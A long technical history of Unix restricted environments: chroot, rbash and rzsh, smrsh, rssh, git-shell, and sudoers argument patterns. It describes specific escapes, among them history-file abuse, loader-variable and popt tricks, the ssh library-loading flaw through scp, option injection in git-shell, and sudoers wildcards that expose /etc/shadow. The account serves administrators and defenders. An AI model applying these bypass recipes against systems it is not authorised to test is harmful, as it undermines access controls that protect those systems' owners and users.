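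None of this removes anything from `vi`. The user can still type `:set shell=/bin/csh`, but the rvi-directory contains no `/bin/csh`. All four of the features that worried Palmer still work, within the directory:

| Feature of `vi` | What a user of `rvi` can do with it |
|---|---|
| Run a shell or another command | Run only the programs that the administrator has put in the directory |
| Read in another file | Read only files in the directory, such as the list of terminal types |
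| Write to another file | Create files only in the directory's `tmp` |
| Switch to another file | Open only files in the directory |

The package did include a shell, so that users could still filter text through commands. Buck's installer placed the system's shell in the directory under the name `rsh`, which makes it restricted, and added a substitute `sh` that only starts `rsh` with the same arguments. Buck warned that scripts still ran without the restrictions. An administrator who wanted no interactive shell could delete both files, but users would then lose the filters. Either way, `chroot` confines users to the directory, even if they get around the restricted shell.

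This was somewhat inconvenient for users. `vi` displayed the temporary name instead of the real one, and anyone who changed the name inside the editor could not save until they changed it back. Hard links cannot cross file systems, so a site with several disks needed an rvi-directory on each. When two people edited files on the same disk, both files had names in the same directory, and only the file permissions kept each user out of the other's file.

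The weakest part of the program is how it finds the directory. `rvi` first looks for the directory's path in the environment variable RVIDIR, which the user may be able to set. A user who can also create directories and executable files could point `rvi` to their own directory and supply their own program called `vi`. `rvi` also copies the path into an 80-character buffer without checking its length, which is dangerous because the program starts with root privileges. An administrator could avoid both problems by compiling in a fixed path. Neither of Radley's posts describes how `rvi` fared on a public system.

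### What could go wrong with `chroot`

Buck relied completely on `chroot`, which Usenet posters had known since at least 1984 needed care. In the thread about whether the restricted shell was secure, someone who had used `chroot` on Xenix to confine a shell worried that a user at the top of the confined tree could escape through `..`, the entry in every directory that leads to its parent. The poster saw no remedy except breaking the `..` link, which would cause problems for `fsck`, the program that checks file systems for damage. Harris replied that when a process at its root directory looks up `..`, the kernel should return the root directory again, as the 4.xBSD and System III and V kernels already did.

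Terry (1984), of Hewlett-Packard, confirmed this for System III and System V, but warned that the `chroot` system call changes what `/` means without moving the process, whose current directory can remain outside the new root. The process can then reach the rest of the file system through relative paths. The `chroot` command also changes directory, and Buck's `chdir` serves the same purpose. Terry's assurance also assumed that no odd links led out of the confined tree.

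Dolotta, Olsson and Petruccelli (1980) pointed out in AT&T's *UNIX User's Manual* that `chroot newroot command >x` creates `x` in the original file system, because the calling shell opens the file first. They also advised extreme caution with special files, which programs use to access devices. A special file for a disk, for example, could give a confined program access to everything on that disk if the file's permissions allowed it.

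By 1990 some administrators were confining whole logins this way. Templeton (1990) had built a miniature file system for his users and linked in the programs they needed. Weitzel (1990) preferred copies, because a linked program is the same file as the system's own, and a mistake in its permissions would let a confined user infect it. By that standard Buck's installer was riskier, since it copied `vi` and the shell only if it could not link them.

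Templeton and Weitzel agreed that the protection held as long as users could not become root. Weitzel thought that even root would find it hard to get out, and would need to know the system well and have an editor for binary files. Terry's gotcha points to an easier way, in which a process with root's rights calls `chroot` again on a subdirectory without moving there. Its current directory is then outside the new root, and the kernel's check on `..` no longer stops it. `rvi` prevented this by giving up root's rights before starting `vi`, provided that nobody had put a set-user-ID program into the directory.

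## Restricted bash and restricted zsh as their manuals describe them

Buck's `rvi` relied on the kernel to confine its users, but shell developers continued to offer restricted modes that work by disabling features. Bash enters its restricted mode when started as `rbash` or with the `-r` option. Zsh, a shell that resembles the Korn shell and is now the default on macOS, gained a similar mode in 1997, and its developers removed it from the source code in 2026. The manuals of both shells came to include warnings that the restrictions are not enough.

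### From four prohibitions to fifteen

AT&T's `rsh` blocked four actions in 1980. Bash's *The Restricted Shell* listed thirteen in the 2004 manual for Bash 3.0 and lists fifteen in the current manual.

| | System III | Bash 3.0 | Bash, development text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions | 4 | 13 | 15 |
| Variables the user may not set | PATH | PATH, SHELL, ENV, BASH_ENV | the same, and HISTFILE |
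| Where the shell refuses a name with a slash | commands | commands, `.`, `hash -p` | the same, and `history` |
| Options that search other directories than PATH | none listed | `command -p` | `command -p`, `. -p` |

All three versions also ban `cd` and output redirection. Bash's remaining restrictions stop the user from replacing the shell with `exec`, loading or re-enabling built-in commands, importing functions or certain options from the environment, and turning restricted mode off.

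Many of the additions concern features that AT&T's shell did not have, each of which offered another way around one of the original four rules. For example, Bash keeps a table of the full paths of programs it has found so that it need not search PATH again, and `hash -p` lets a user add entries to it. Someone could attach the name `notes` to `/bin/sh` and then run the shell by typing `notes`, which contains no slash. Restricted bash therefore refuses paths with a slash in `hash -p`. Users could still change the table through the BASH_CMDS variable until the developers closed that gap, as Bash's *CHANGES 4.4* records. Red Hat's *CVE-2019-9924* rates the flaw as only moderate because nobody should use a restricted shell alone as a security feature, since it is very hard to configure and several bypasses exist.

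The ban on `command -p` protects PATH more directly, because the option makes Bash ignore the administrator's PATH and search default directories that hold all the standard programs. BASH_ENV is dangerous because it names a file that Bash reads before it runs a script. Scripts run without restrictions, so a user who could set the variable could make any permitted Bash script run the user's own commands first.

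The entries on history came from a bug report, *Potential restricted bash escape by modifying history file* (Diffie, 2020). Bash writes the lines a user types to the file named in HISTFILE, including lines that it refused to run. Diffie explained that a user could point the variable at a startup file such as `.bashrc`. The refused command then ran at the next login, because Bash reads startup files before it applies the restrictions. The `history` command could also write to a file directly. Neither method used `>`, so the ban on output redirection did not apply. Diffie thought this would work in most configurations. Ramey replied the next day that all the examples involved a "poorly configured restricted shell", but he agreed that the change was worth making. Since version 5.1, Bash has made HISTFILE read-only in restricted shells.

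The newest entry in Bash's list of restrictions bans the `-p` option of the dot command (`.`), which reads a file and runs its lines in the current shell. Bash 3.0 already refused to let restricted users give this command a file name containing a slash, perhaps because error messages can reveal a file's contents, as in Schwartz's story of the login with no commands. Version 5.3 added `-p`, which lets the user choose the directories to search and would have let a restricted user reach a file anywhere without putting a slash in its name. The same version extended an older rule against `enable -f`, which loads compiled code into the shell as a new built-in command. Bash's *CHANGES 5.3* notes that restricted shells now also refuse a shorthand form without the `-f`.

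Ritchie was said to have broken every restricted shell made by removing features from the regular one. This history suggests that he could do so because whoever adds a feature to the regular shell has to notice how it affects the restricted one. Even the fifteen rules do not block input redirection with `<`, so an `rbash` user can still display any file the account may read, using only built-in commands.

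### The conditions in the Bash manual

The 3.0 manual listed the prohibitions and gave no advice on using them. Ramey (2012) defended this, writing that the manual page should describe how Bash behaves, not provide a tutorial on restricted environments. Three years later, a user complained that anyone could leave the restricted shell by running `chroot / bash`. Bustamante López (2015) answered that this was not a bug, because the administrator must supply a PATH with only secure programs, but suggested that the manual should perhaps mention this. The developers have since added a paragraph that calls the mode "only one component of a useful restricted environment" and describes the other components.

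**Few verified commands.** The developers single out commands with shell escapes as particularly vulnerable. Bustamante López named GNU `sed`, `nvi`, `vim`, `ed` and `emacs`. All are interactive editors except `sed`, which edits text as it passes through a pipeline. An administrator might easily take it for a harmless filter, but the GNU version has a command that runs other programs. Commands that copy files are also risky. In 2017 someone reported that the rule against slashes in command names did not stop a user from running an executable file in the current directory. The demonstration began with `cp /bin/sh .`, and Ramey (2017) argued that the restrictions had already failed at that point, since being able to run `cp` implied that nobody had cleaned up PATH.

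**The user should be moved to a directory they can't write to, other than the home directory.** As with `rsh`, the user must not be able to change the startup files in the home directory. Moving the user elsewhere only helps if the home directory is also protected, because a permitted program may be able to write there using its full path. Ramey's 2012 advice was to make both `.profile` and the home directory read-only.

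Unlike the present manual, however, Ramey recommended leaving the user in a scratch directory with write access, and recalled using `~/work` for this about 25 years earlier. The manual now calls for a directory without write access, which is safer but, like AT&T's assumption about permissions, leaves users unable to create files. An administrator whose users need to create files will probably have to accept something like Ramey's older arrangement and keep `.` out of PATH.

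**No shell scripts.** Scripts run without the restrictions in `rbash`, as they did in `rsh`. AT&T relied on this for its menus of scripts, but the Bash developers advise against allowing scripts at all. Even a script that the user can't edit may be unsafe. In a problem reported in 2001, a user could export a function from the restricted shell and have a badly written script in the permitted PATH run it without restrictions. If the script called `grep` by its bare name, for example, it could run the user's own function called `grep`, because Bash looks for functions first. Ramey (2001) fixed this by no longer letting a restricted shell export function definitions. None of the fifteen prohibitions rules out scripts, so the administrator has to keep them out of the user's reach.

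A program that shows its output through a pager will run whatever command the PAGER environment variable is set to. Clearing PAGER at login isn't enough, because the user can set it again at the prompt. Restricted bash protects only five variables, so the administrator has to make any others, including PAGER, read-only.

The development text of the Bash manual warns against symbolic links in the working directory, but the manual page that GNU publishes does not. Because a link's name needs no slash, Bash would accept it as an argument to `history`, for example, and write the history to the file that the link points to. Making the directory read-only does not prevent this, because the kernel checks the target file's permissions when a program writes through a link.

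In 2003 Ramey wrote that administrators must make sure PATH is correct, and he recommended using `rbash` as the login shell rather than turning on restrictions in `.bashrc`. Ramey (2015) called restricted mode "essentially useless" if PATH contains anything but trusted commands or if the startup file leaves the user in the home directory.

Ramey's remark to Rik Farrow in January 2025, that a root shell obtained through `su` was "an administrator problem", fits this pattern, but he had misunderstood the case. Farrow explained that the accounts on his AT&T machine existed to run single jobs as root. Logging in as `backup`, for instance, ran a `.profile` that set up the restrictions and started the backup script. Typing `su backup` gave an unrestricted root shell, because only `su -` runs the account's `.profile`. Ramey's advice about PATH would not have helped, since the `.profile` that set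 PATH never ran. Ramey acknowledged that he had been thinking of someone breaking out of a restricted environment, whereas Farrow's users had never entered one.

### The warning in the Zsh manual

Restricted zsh protects more variables than restricted Bash. The *Restricted Shell* section of the zsh manual lists seventeen that the user cannot change, including IFS, which the two men at Bell Labs had emptied for their trick, and four that affect which libraries a program loads. Restricted zsh also stops users from giving an external command a false name in argument 0.

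The chapter nevertheless contains a blunter warning than Bash's. PATH determines which programs the user can start from the prompt, but, as in Bash, the restrictions don't apply to those programs, which can start any others. The manual's example is `env`, which prints the environment or runs another command in a modified one. An administrator might permit it so that users can check their settings, but a user can also give it the path of any program to run. Zsh's rule against slashes doesn't apply, because the path is an argument and the command name is just `env`. A programmer could remove a shell escape from an editor because it is a side feature, but running other commands is much of what `env` is for.

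Restricting variables also protects less than it seems to. A user who may run a Perl or Python script can set PERL5LIB or PYTHONPATH so that the script loads the user's code. On GNU systems, GCONV_PATH can do the same to any command that converts text between character sets. Declaring these variables read-only does not prevent this in Zsh, because the user can undo the declaration. Some of Zsh's optional modules, such as `zsh/files` and `zsh/system`, also bypass most of the restrictions.

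In 2019, Stephane Chazelas had told the Zsh Mailing List that the developers should deprecate restricted mode, or at least warn against using it, and he supplied a draft. He complained that his first attempt had gone mostly unnoticed, "except maybe by Chet", presumably Ramey. The Bash manual now ends with very similar advice. Chazelas recommended chroot jails, containers and zones, and Bash's developers recommend jails, zones or containers. With FreeBSD's jails, Solaris's zones and Linux's containers, the kernel limits which files and processes a program can see. They differ in strength from a plain `chroot`, which has the weaknesses that Terry described in 1984.

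### Removal from Zsh

The Zsh manual had also warned that the feature might disappear. In late January 2026, nearly six years after Diffie's report about Bash, someone reported an escape through Zsh's built-in history commands. A few days later Kiddle (2026), one of the developers, proposed dropping the mode. He considered the variables that control the loader, which loads a program's libraries, a major flaw in the whole concept of a restricted shell. Zsh blocked LD_PRELOAD, which can make a permitted program load other code, but not LD_DEBUG_OUTPUT, which on Linux can get around a ban on writing files. These variables vary between operating systems, and Kiddle did not think the shell should be responsible for blocking them. His objection applies at least as strongly to Bash, whose prohibitions mention no loader variables.

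Kiddle's first patch kept the option but made it do nothing, so that old configurations would still start. A subscriber to the Zsh Mailing List objected that administrators who updated without reading about the change would lose their protection, and wanted the shell to exit with an error instead. Kiddle then removed the option, so that `zsh --restricted` fails, and later agreed that starting Zsh as `rzsh` should fail too. Somebody will notice a login that stops working, but a restriction may disappear without anyone noticing.

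The Zsh developers removed restricted mode from the source code on 14 April 2026. According to the note attached to the change, there are too many potential ways to break out, and more secure alternatives exist. The developers announce the removal in the notes for version 5.10. In July 2026 the current release was still 5.9.2, according to Falstad's *The Z Shell Manual* (2026).

Nobody on the list defended restricted mode as a security measure. Schaefer (2026) could think of only one reason to keep it, "accident prevention", and compared it to `noclobber`, a shell option that stops `>` from overwriting an existing file. Bash's restricted mode is still useful for keeping a cooperative user in one directory with a short menu of commands, and for stopping a mistyped redirection from destroying a file. An administrator can also run it inside a container, where the kernel still limits a user who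 gets out of the shell. Diffie similarly expected his own method to be harder to use against someone confined by `chroot` with limited write access.

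## Shells built for one job: smrsh, rssh and git-shell

To restrict a full shell, Zsh's developers had to find every feature that someone could misuse. A programmer can instead write a small program that accepts a few commands and refuses everything else. The administrator then installs it in place of the ordinary shell. Eric Allman wrote smrsh for commands in users' mail settings, Derek Martin wrote rssh for copying files to and from a server, and the developers of Git, a program that tracks versions of source code, wrote git-shell for access to repositories.

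### smrsh and its directory

Sendmail, long the usual mail delivery program on Unix, can pass incoming messages to other programs. A user sets this up by writing a line with `|` and a command in a file called `.forward`. A popular choice is `vacation`, which replies that the user is away. Sendmail originally ran these commands with `/bin/sh`. In November 1993 CERT, the computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, warned in *Sendmail vulnerability* (1993) that a flaw let anyone, even on another machine, run programs as any user except root. CERT suggested three workarounds until vendors had patches. One was to replace `/bin/sh` in sendmail's configuration with smrsh, the "sendmail restricted shell". Eric Allman wrote smrsh and had also written the original sendmail.

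smrsh removes any path from the program's name and looks for the bare name in one directory, which the administrator fills. In Berkeley's *smrsh* (1993), the original manual page, this directory is `/usr/adm/sm.bin`. Both `/usr/bin/vacation` and `/home/server/mydir/bin/vacation` therefore lead to `/usr/adm/sm.bin/vacation`. If the directory has no program of that name, the message bounces. AT&T's `rsh` refused command names with a slash, whereas smrsh discards the path, so most existing `.forward` files could stay as they were.

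smrsh then hands the line to the ordinary `/bin/sh`, so unlike a restricted shell it does not itself interpret the text it has checked. To keep `/bin/sh` from doing more than run one program, smrsh rejects lines that contain certain characters. Sendmail's developers later relaxed this rule but became stricter about which programs belong in the directory:

| | Manual of 1993 | Manual of 2013 |
|---|---|---|
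| Rejected characters | backquote, `<`, `>`, `\|`, `;`, `&`, `$`, `(`, `)`, line breaks | the same without `\|` and `&`, to allow `\|\|` and `&&` |
| Built-in shell commands allowed | none listed | `exec`, `exit`, `echo` |
| The mail filter `procmail` | a reasonable addition | "a very bad idea" |

Sendmail's *smrsh* (2013) reverses earlier advice on `procmail` because users can make it run any program through their own configuration file. CERT's *README smrsh* advises administrators to draw up the list of allowed commands from those already in the system's alias file and users' `.forward` files, and to leave out interpreters, including `sed`. Only root should be able to modify the programs.

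Version 8.10's looser character rule allowed `||`, which is useful when a program that archives mail fails. Sendmail normally bounces the message. With `|| exit 75` after the command, the shell returns a code that makes sendmail keep the message in its queue instead, as O'Reilly's *How smrsh Works* explains. But `||` also lets a line contain a second command.

Endler (2002), in *Sendmail smrsh bypass vulnerabilities*, reported that smrsh checked only the first command on a line. A user could start the line with a name that smrsh would find in its directory but that the shell could not run, because it referred to the directory itself. When that command failed, the shell ran the second, which smrsh had not checked. Another method exploited the code that removed paths. Endler noted that an attacker needed an account and gained only that account's rights. The flaws still mattered on mail servers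 that gave users no shell, since such machines often have weaker protection against local users.

Allman's original version rejected `|`, so the first method could not have worked there. Sendmail's developers issued a patch and, in version 8.12.7, restricted commands to regular files and symbolic links, according to Sendmail (2003). They also called smrsh "basically useless" at sites that offer `procmail`. Fixing how smrsh reads a line cannot help if a permitted program will run any command the user gives it. Debian still ships smrsh with sendmail.

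### rssh and the options of other people's programs

Many administrators want to let people copy files to a server without letting them run commands there. This is awkward with OpenSSH, the usual remote login software, because the `scp` on the user's machine copies files by asking the server to run `scp` too, in a special server mode. The server passes this request, as a line of text, to the user's login shell.

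rssh took the place of that shell. As ESnet's *rssh Vulnerability* (2019) recounts, it allowed only `scp` and `sftp`, another file transfer program, and later also `rdist`, `rsync` and `cvs`. The administrator enabled each one in a configuration file, and could also confine users with `chroot`. If the file enabled nothing, rssh locked the users out.

However, anyone with an account can send the server their own command line instead of letting `scp` write it, with any options the program accepts. rssh therefore had to recognise dangerous options, which it did with a denylist.

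Martin (2012) disclosed in *rssh security announcement* that users could bypass rssh by manipulating environment variables. He wrote that the project was old and that he had no interest in maintaining it further, but fixes for this and another flaw appeared later that year.

In January 2019 the security team of ESnet, an American research network, found a way to run arbitrary code through `scp`. The user uploads a library file, which rssh permits, then asks the server to run `scp` as a client that copies a file back to the same server. `scp` starts `ssh` to make the copy, and `ssh` has a setting that names a library to load for handling cryptographic keys. If the setting points to the uploaded file, `ssh` loads it and runs the code inside.

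Martin argued on the project's mailing list that administrators should already have made users' `ssh` configuration files read-only. Read-only files would have stopped only one of ESnet's three methods. The other two gave the setting in the `scp` command itself or named a different configuration file.

Russ Allbery, who maintained Debian's rssh package, replaced the check on `scp` with an allowlist. According to *Accepted rssh 2.3.4-9 source into unstable* (Allbery, 2019), the new check accepted only server-mode flags and a single argument. He knew this would break one way of copying between two remote machines and considered that acceptable. It also stopped users from downloading several files at once and blocked programs that used the libssh2 library, which sends the same flags in a slightly different form. Muehlenhoff (2019) announced the libssh2 fix in *rssh security update*. Another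 member of the mailing list pointed out to Allbery that rssh had never checked arguments when it ran a command inside a `chroot`, and he fixed that too.

Meanwhile Nick Cleaton had found flaws in the support for `rsync`, which copies only the parts of files that have changed. Russ Allbery (2019), in *rssh vulnerabilities in rsync support*, describes one involving popt, a library that Debian's `rsync` uses to read its options. popt also reads a configuration file in the user's home directory, and that file can give a harmless option a new meaning, such as running a program. A user who could upload the file with `rsync` could then send a command line that passed rssh's checks but ran a program. Allbery, who had not known that popt existed, worked around the problem by removing the HOME variable so that popt could not find the file, but he warned that a change in popt could undo this.

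Cleaton also found that rssh mishandled `--`, which by convention marks the end of a program's options. If a user gave `--` as the value of another option, rssh stopped checking for dangerous options, but `rsync` still read them.

Between 28 January and 18 February 2019, Allbery prepared four revisions of the package, two of them to repair what the first had broken. That November, an administrator complained that a backup setup in use since 2012 had stopped working because the patched rssh refused an option it needed. Allbery replied that he could not convince himself that the option was safe.

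By then Martin had told users to consider rssh "insecurable, and unmaintained" for serious purposes. FreeBSD removed rssh from its software collection in June 2019, giving the reason as "Abandoned by upstream" (FreshPorts, *rssh*). Gentoo, a Linux distribution, dropped it a year later. Gentoo's *GLSA 202007-29* (2020) suggests that OpenSSH's own configuration may provide similar restrictions.

### git-shell and the help option

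Git also works over ssh. When a programmer sends changes to a server or fetches them, the programmer's copy of Git asks the server to run a matching command. To permit only this, an administrator can give the account git-shell as its login shell. An early version of the manual lists two permitted commands, `git-receive-pack` and `git-upload-pack`, each with one required argument. The current manual adds `git upload-archive`, a separate command that imitates a server for the older version control system CVS, and any commands the administrator puts in a directory called `git-shell-commands`.

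The argument is normally the name of a repository. In April 2017 a researcher using the name Timo found that git-shell accepted a name beginning with a dash, which the Git command treated as an option. The help option opened a manual page in the pager `less`, and Red Hat's *CVE-2017-8386* warns that users could view and manipulate files through the pager.

`less` can also run commands, but it passes them to the user's login shell. If the login shell was git-shell, it refused them. This accidental second barrier resembles the old trick of setting SHELL to a harmless program. Some sites keep an ordinary login shell and have the ssh server start git-shell through a forced command, which replaces whatever the client asked for. According to Arch Linux's *ASA-201705-14* (2017), a user at such a site might have been able to run arbitrary commands. Timo (2017), in *git shell bypass by abusing less*,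 recommended an ssh setting that denies the client a terminal, so that `less` is not interactive.

Git's developers released fixes for ten versions on 10 May, fifteen days after his report. Refusing repository names that begin with a dash closes the hole, and hardly anyone needs such a name.

### Why git-shell lasted and rssh did not

Martin and Allbery explained at length why rssh failed. For git-shell the reasons have to come from comparing the designs.

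| | Programs it permits | What the user may add | Who maintains those programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| smrsh | whatever is in the directory | any arguments without the rejected characters | mostly other projects |
| rssh | up to five | arguments not on a denylist | other projects |
| git-shell | three Git commands, a CVS substitute and the administrator's own | one argument for the Git commands | Git, except for the administrator's own |

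**Number of commands.** Martin blamed users for repeatedly asking for more programs, and himself for giving in and adding `cvs` and `rsync`. Allbery accepted one such request for Debian, regretted it and refused the rest. But five programs are not many more than four, and ESnet's flaw involved `scp`, which rssh had supported from the beginning.

Allbery also considered allowing a single command, using a script that would ignore the client's request and always run `rsync` in server mode with the same options. Martin called this the best possible approach, though it gave up all flexibility. Ten days after suggesting it, Allbery realised that a user who could write to the home directory could still defeat it through popt's configuration file. A short list is easier to examine, but the number of commands is not enough to judge whether it is safe.

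**Control over options** is a better explanation. git-shell has to check one argument, and its developers can describe the allowed form in a sentence. rssh had to check complete command lines for programs with dozens of options. In SourceForge's *rssh-discuss Mailing List for rssh*, Allbery called the denylist too fragile, but he also found an allowlist hard to write because the server modes of many of these programs were complicated and undocumented. His first allowlist broke some clients, which is evidence of that difficulty.

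Controlling the options would still not have been enough for rssh. ESnet's method and the popt flaw both began with an uploaded file, and rssh existed to allow uploads. A user could therefore supply the library or configuration that a permitted program would later read. git-shell was easier to secure because pushing to a Git repository does not normally let someone place a file of any name in the home directory.

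Both git-shell and rssh could accept the command `cvs server`. rssh ran the real CVS, which Allbery suspected was still insecure after his patches because it had so many features. git-shell runs a substitute that belongs to Git, so the same developers can change both the checker and the program it runs. Martin thought a robust replacement for rssh would need the same arrangement, with OpenSSH's developers building the restrictions into their own tools. He acknowledged that they had done this for `sftp`, including support for `chroot`.

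`rsync` comes with a similar script, `rrsync`, which reads the entire command line and tries to keep users within one directory. Allbery understood that it used `rsync`'s own source code to decide which options to allow, but he said only that "It *might* be safe?"

Having one project maintain both the checker and the programs it allows does not prevent mistakes. Git's developers overlooked their own help option, and Zsh's developers gave up on their restricted shell even though they controlled every part of it. smrsh has lasted although it allows programs from any source, and its 2002 flaw was in how smrsh itself parsed the command line. But a single project can fix its mistakes without guessing how somebody else's program will behave. The checker is also more likely to have a maintainer. Martin had lost interest in rssh by 2012, whereas git-shell is a small part of a program that many people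 have reason to maintain.

Control over the options and the files they refer to probably did most to make git-shell easier to secure, and being part of Git helped keep it maintained. A programmer can get both by writing the server as well as the check. In 2022 Logan P. told the SourceForge list that he had written an `sftp` server in Python that could do only what he had implemented. Users saw a virtual file system, and the public version had no shell to escape to. It ran at about a tenth of OpenSSH's speed and could not create symbolic links. He left out `scp` and `rsync` because they normally run a program on the server. He thought the correct way to support them safely was to imitate them inside his own program, but that this was probably more work than it was worth.

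## Wildcards and exclusions in sudoers command lists

A rule in the sudoers file can describe a program's arguments as well as its path, so an administrator can limit the arguments of any program, much as git-shell does for Git. However, because of how sudo compares arguments, many rules allow more than they appear to.

### Who, where, as whom and what

In the manual that Arch Linux publishes, sudo's developers sum up the format of a rule as "who where = (as_whom) what". dgb's entry has all four parts:

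```
dgb boulder = (operator) /bin/ls, /bin/kill, /usr/bin/lprm
```

| Part | In this entry | What else can stand there |
|---|---|---|
| Who | `dgb` | a group such as `%operator`, or a numeric user ID |
| Where | `boulder` | an IP address, a network, or `ALL` |
| As whom | `(operator)` | several users, with permitted groups after a colon; if the part is missing, root |
| What | three paths | a directory, a path with arguments, a pattern, or `ALL` |

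Naming the machine lets a site copy one sudoers file to all its computers. An administrator can also define an alias, a name in capitals that stands for a list, and write `SHELLS` instead of the paths of six shells.

The part in parentheses applies to every command after it until another one replaces it. If the administrator changes the entry to `(operator) /bin/ls, (root) /bin/kill, /usr/bin/lprm`, dgb runs `lprm` as root too. The `NOPASSWD` tag, which lets the user run a command without entering a password, carries over in the same way. If an administrator puts it before one harmless command and later adds more commands to the end of the line, those also run without a password.

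The order of entries also matters. When several match a request, sudo uses the last one, even if an earlier one is more specific, so a prohibition works only if no later entry permits the same command. This is easy to get wrong when sudo reads its rules from a directory of separate files, because it sorts the file names as text. The developers warn that it would load `1_whoops` after `10_second`.

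### How sudo compares arguments

Sudo compares the program's path and its arguments separately. In the path, a wildcard does not match a slash, so `/usr/bin/*` covers `/usr/bin/who` but not `/usr/bin/X11/xterm`. If nothing follows the path in the rule, the user may give any arguments. If only `""` follows, the user may give none. Otherwise sudo joins the user's arguments into one string and compares it with the rest of the rule, where `*` matches any characters, including spaces and slashes.

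Here is how several rules for an imaginary program, `/usr/local/bin/backup`, would treat three requests:

| After the path in the rule | `backup` | `backup full` | `backup full --to=/etc` |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | allows | allows | allows |
| `""` | allows | refuses | refuses |
| `*` | allows | allows | allows |
| `?*` | refuses | allows | allows |
| `full` | refuses | allows | refuses |
| `full*` | refuses | allows | allows |

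A user on sudo's mailing list was puzzled that a rule ending in `/root/.acme/acme.sh *` also allowed the script to run with no arguments. Miller (2023), in *A question on the same formatted glob, working differently between users*, replied that `*` means zero or more arguments. A lone `*` after the path therefore doesn't restrict the arguments, although it looks as if it does.

### A rule for reading one log

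Suppose an administrator wants the members of the group `operator` to read the system log. Linux systems often keep it in `/var/log/messages` and move older entries to files such as `messages.1`, so the administrator uses a wildcard. The manual discusses this rule:

```
%operator ALL = /bin/cat /var/log/messages*
```

An operator can now run `sudo cat /var/log/messages.1`, as intended. But the operator can also run `sudo cat /var/log/messages /etc/shadow`, and the second file holds the password hashes. Sudo handles that request as follows:

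1. It receives `cat`, `/var/log/messages` and `/etc/shadow` from the shell as separate strings.
2. It finds `cat` at `/bin/cat`, the path in the rule.
3. It joins the two arguments into `/var/log/messages /etc/shadow`.
4. It compares this string with `/var/log/messages*`. The first 17 characters are identical, and the wildcard matches everything after them, including the space.
5. It runs `/bin/cat` as root with the original two arguments, and `cat` prints both files.

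Sudo has an advantage over a program that checks the text of a shell line, because the argument vector shows where each argument ends. But sudo joins the arguments into one string just before the comparison and loses these boundaries, even though a command such as `cat` still receives two file names as separate arguments.

The mistake is easy to make because the same pattern typed at a shell prompt would match only file names. *Entries in sudoers files that include * do not behave like shell globs*, a report in Ubuntu's bug tracker on Launchpad, describes an almost identical rule and suggests that most users would not expect the result. With a broader pattern such as `/var/log/*`, a user doesn't need the second argument. The wildcard also matches slashes, so a single path that starts in `/var/log` and climbs out through `..` can reach any file.

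Replacing `cat` with a pager does not help. The security firm Compass Security analysed a rule that let a user run `/bin/less /var/log/*` as root. `less` accepts several files, and the command `:n` moves to the next one. The firm recommended permitting only a script that checks its input. Sudo's developers likewise advise handling anything complicated in a script outside sudoers. McFerrin's 1984 wrapper took the same approach. Unlike a sudoers pattern, a script can examine each argument separately. But the script runs as root, so its author has to get the quoting and the paths right.

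### Testing the manual's regular expression

Since version 1.9.10, sudo has also accepted regular expressions, a more precise pattern language in which the author can specify which characters may appear and how often. The developers rewrite the log rule like this:

```
%operator ALL = /bin/cat ^/var/log/messages[^[:space:]]*$
```

The `^` and `$` anchor the expression to the start and end of the argument string, and `[^[:space:]]*` matches any number of characters other than white space. Sudo still joins the arguments into one string, but a second file adds a space, so the expression does not match.

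The manual says that the expression matches only a single file whose name begins with `/var/log/messages`. The path must begin that way, but `cat` can still open a file elsewhere because the expression permits slashes. If there is a directory called `/var/log/messages.d`, an operator can ask for `/var/log/messages.d/../../../etc/shadow`. This path contains no white space, so it matches, and the kernel resolves it to `/etc/shadow`, which holds the password hashes. The directory has to exist because the kernel looks up each part of the path in turn. Most systems probably have no such directory, and ordinary users normally can't create one in `/var/log`. But an administrator who later installs a program that creates one has no reason to think of the sudoers rule.

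Adding a slash to the forbidden characters closes the gap:

```
%operator ALL = /bin/cat ^/var/log/messages[^/[:space:]]*$
```

Without a slash after `messages`, the path cannot leave `/var/log`. An administrator who knows how the system names its old logs can go further and describe only those names. This version allows `messages`, optionally followed by a dot or hyphen and some digits:

```
%operator ALL = /bin/cat ^/var/log/messages([.-][0-9]+)?$
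```

| Arguments to `cat` | Wildcard | Manual's expression | Without slashes | Digits only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/var/log/messages.1` | allows | allows | allows | allows |
| `/var/log/messages.old` | allows | allows | allows | refuses |
| `/var/log/messages /var/log/messages.1` | allows | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| `/var/log/messages /etc/shadow` | allows | refuses | refuses | refuses |
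| `/var/log/messages.d/../../../etc/shadow` | allows | allows | refuses | refuses |

All three expressions block the harmless request in the third row. An operator who types `sudo cat /var/log/messages*` will run into this once the shell has expanded the pattern. None of the expressions detects symbolic links, so the rule still relies on untrusted users being unable to create files in `/var/log`.

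The Sudo project's blog uses an even narrower expression for a similar rule, `^/var/log/[a-zA-Z0-9]+$`. In the post's tests, it blocked both a second file and a path with `..`. It also blocks `messages.1`, because of the dot. The post acknowledges that regular expressions are hard to debug and may be hard to understand even the next day, but still recommends them because simple wildcards easily allow more than intended.

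Sudo requires every regular expression to start with `^` and end with `$`, which prevents the common mistake of matching a string that merely contains the permitted text. A pattern can still match too much if it uses `|` without parentheses. The manual's example `sudoedit ^/etc/(motd|issue|hosts)$` lets a user edit three files. Without the parentheses, `|` would split the whole expression into alternatives, and the first, `^/etc/motd`, would match any string that starts with `/etc/motd`.

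### Changing any password but root's

Another of the manual's examples lets pete reset other people's passwords on a group of machines called HPPA:

```
pete HPPA = /usr/bin/passwd [A-Za-z]*, !/usr/bin/passwd *root*
```

The first pattern requires the argument string to start with a letter, so it doesn't allow strings that start with an option. It also doesn't allow `passwd` without arguments, which would change root's own password because sudo runs the program as root. The `!` makes the second item an exclusion that blocks any argument string containing `root`. The exclusion takes precedence because it comes last.

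The developers point out that pete can also run `passwd username --expire`. Sudo joins the arguments into `username --expire`. The first letter matches `[A-Za-z]`, and `*` matches everything after it, including the space and the hyphens. The string doesn't contain `root`, so the exclusion doesn't apply. On systems that use GNU's code for reading options, programs accept options after other arguments, so `passwd` expires the user's password, forcing the user to choose a new one. The pattern would be adequate if `passwd` accepted options only before other arguments, so its safety can differ between two systems with the same sudoers file.

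A looser exclusion does more harm. In another test on its blog, the Sudo project excluded only `passwd root`, without wildcards. Sudo refused that exact command but allowed `passwd root -l`, which locks root's password, and `passwd root -u`, which unlocks it. Pete's rule would have blocked both, because `*root*` matches the name anywhere in the string. It would also stop him from changing the password of a user named `groot`.

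The developers consider this kind of rule impossible to write safely with wildcards and offer a regular expression:

```
john ALL = /usr/bin/passwd ^[a-zA-Z0-9_]+$, !/usr/bin/passwd root
```

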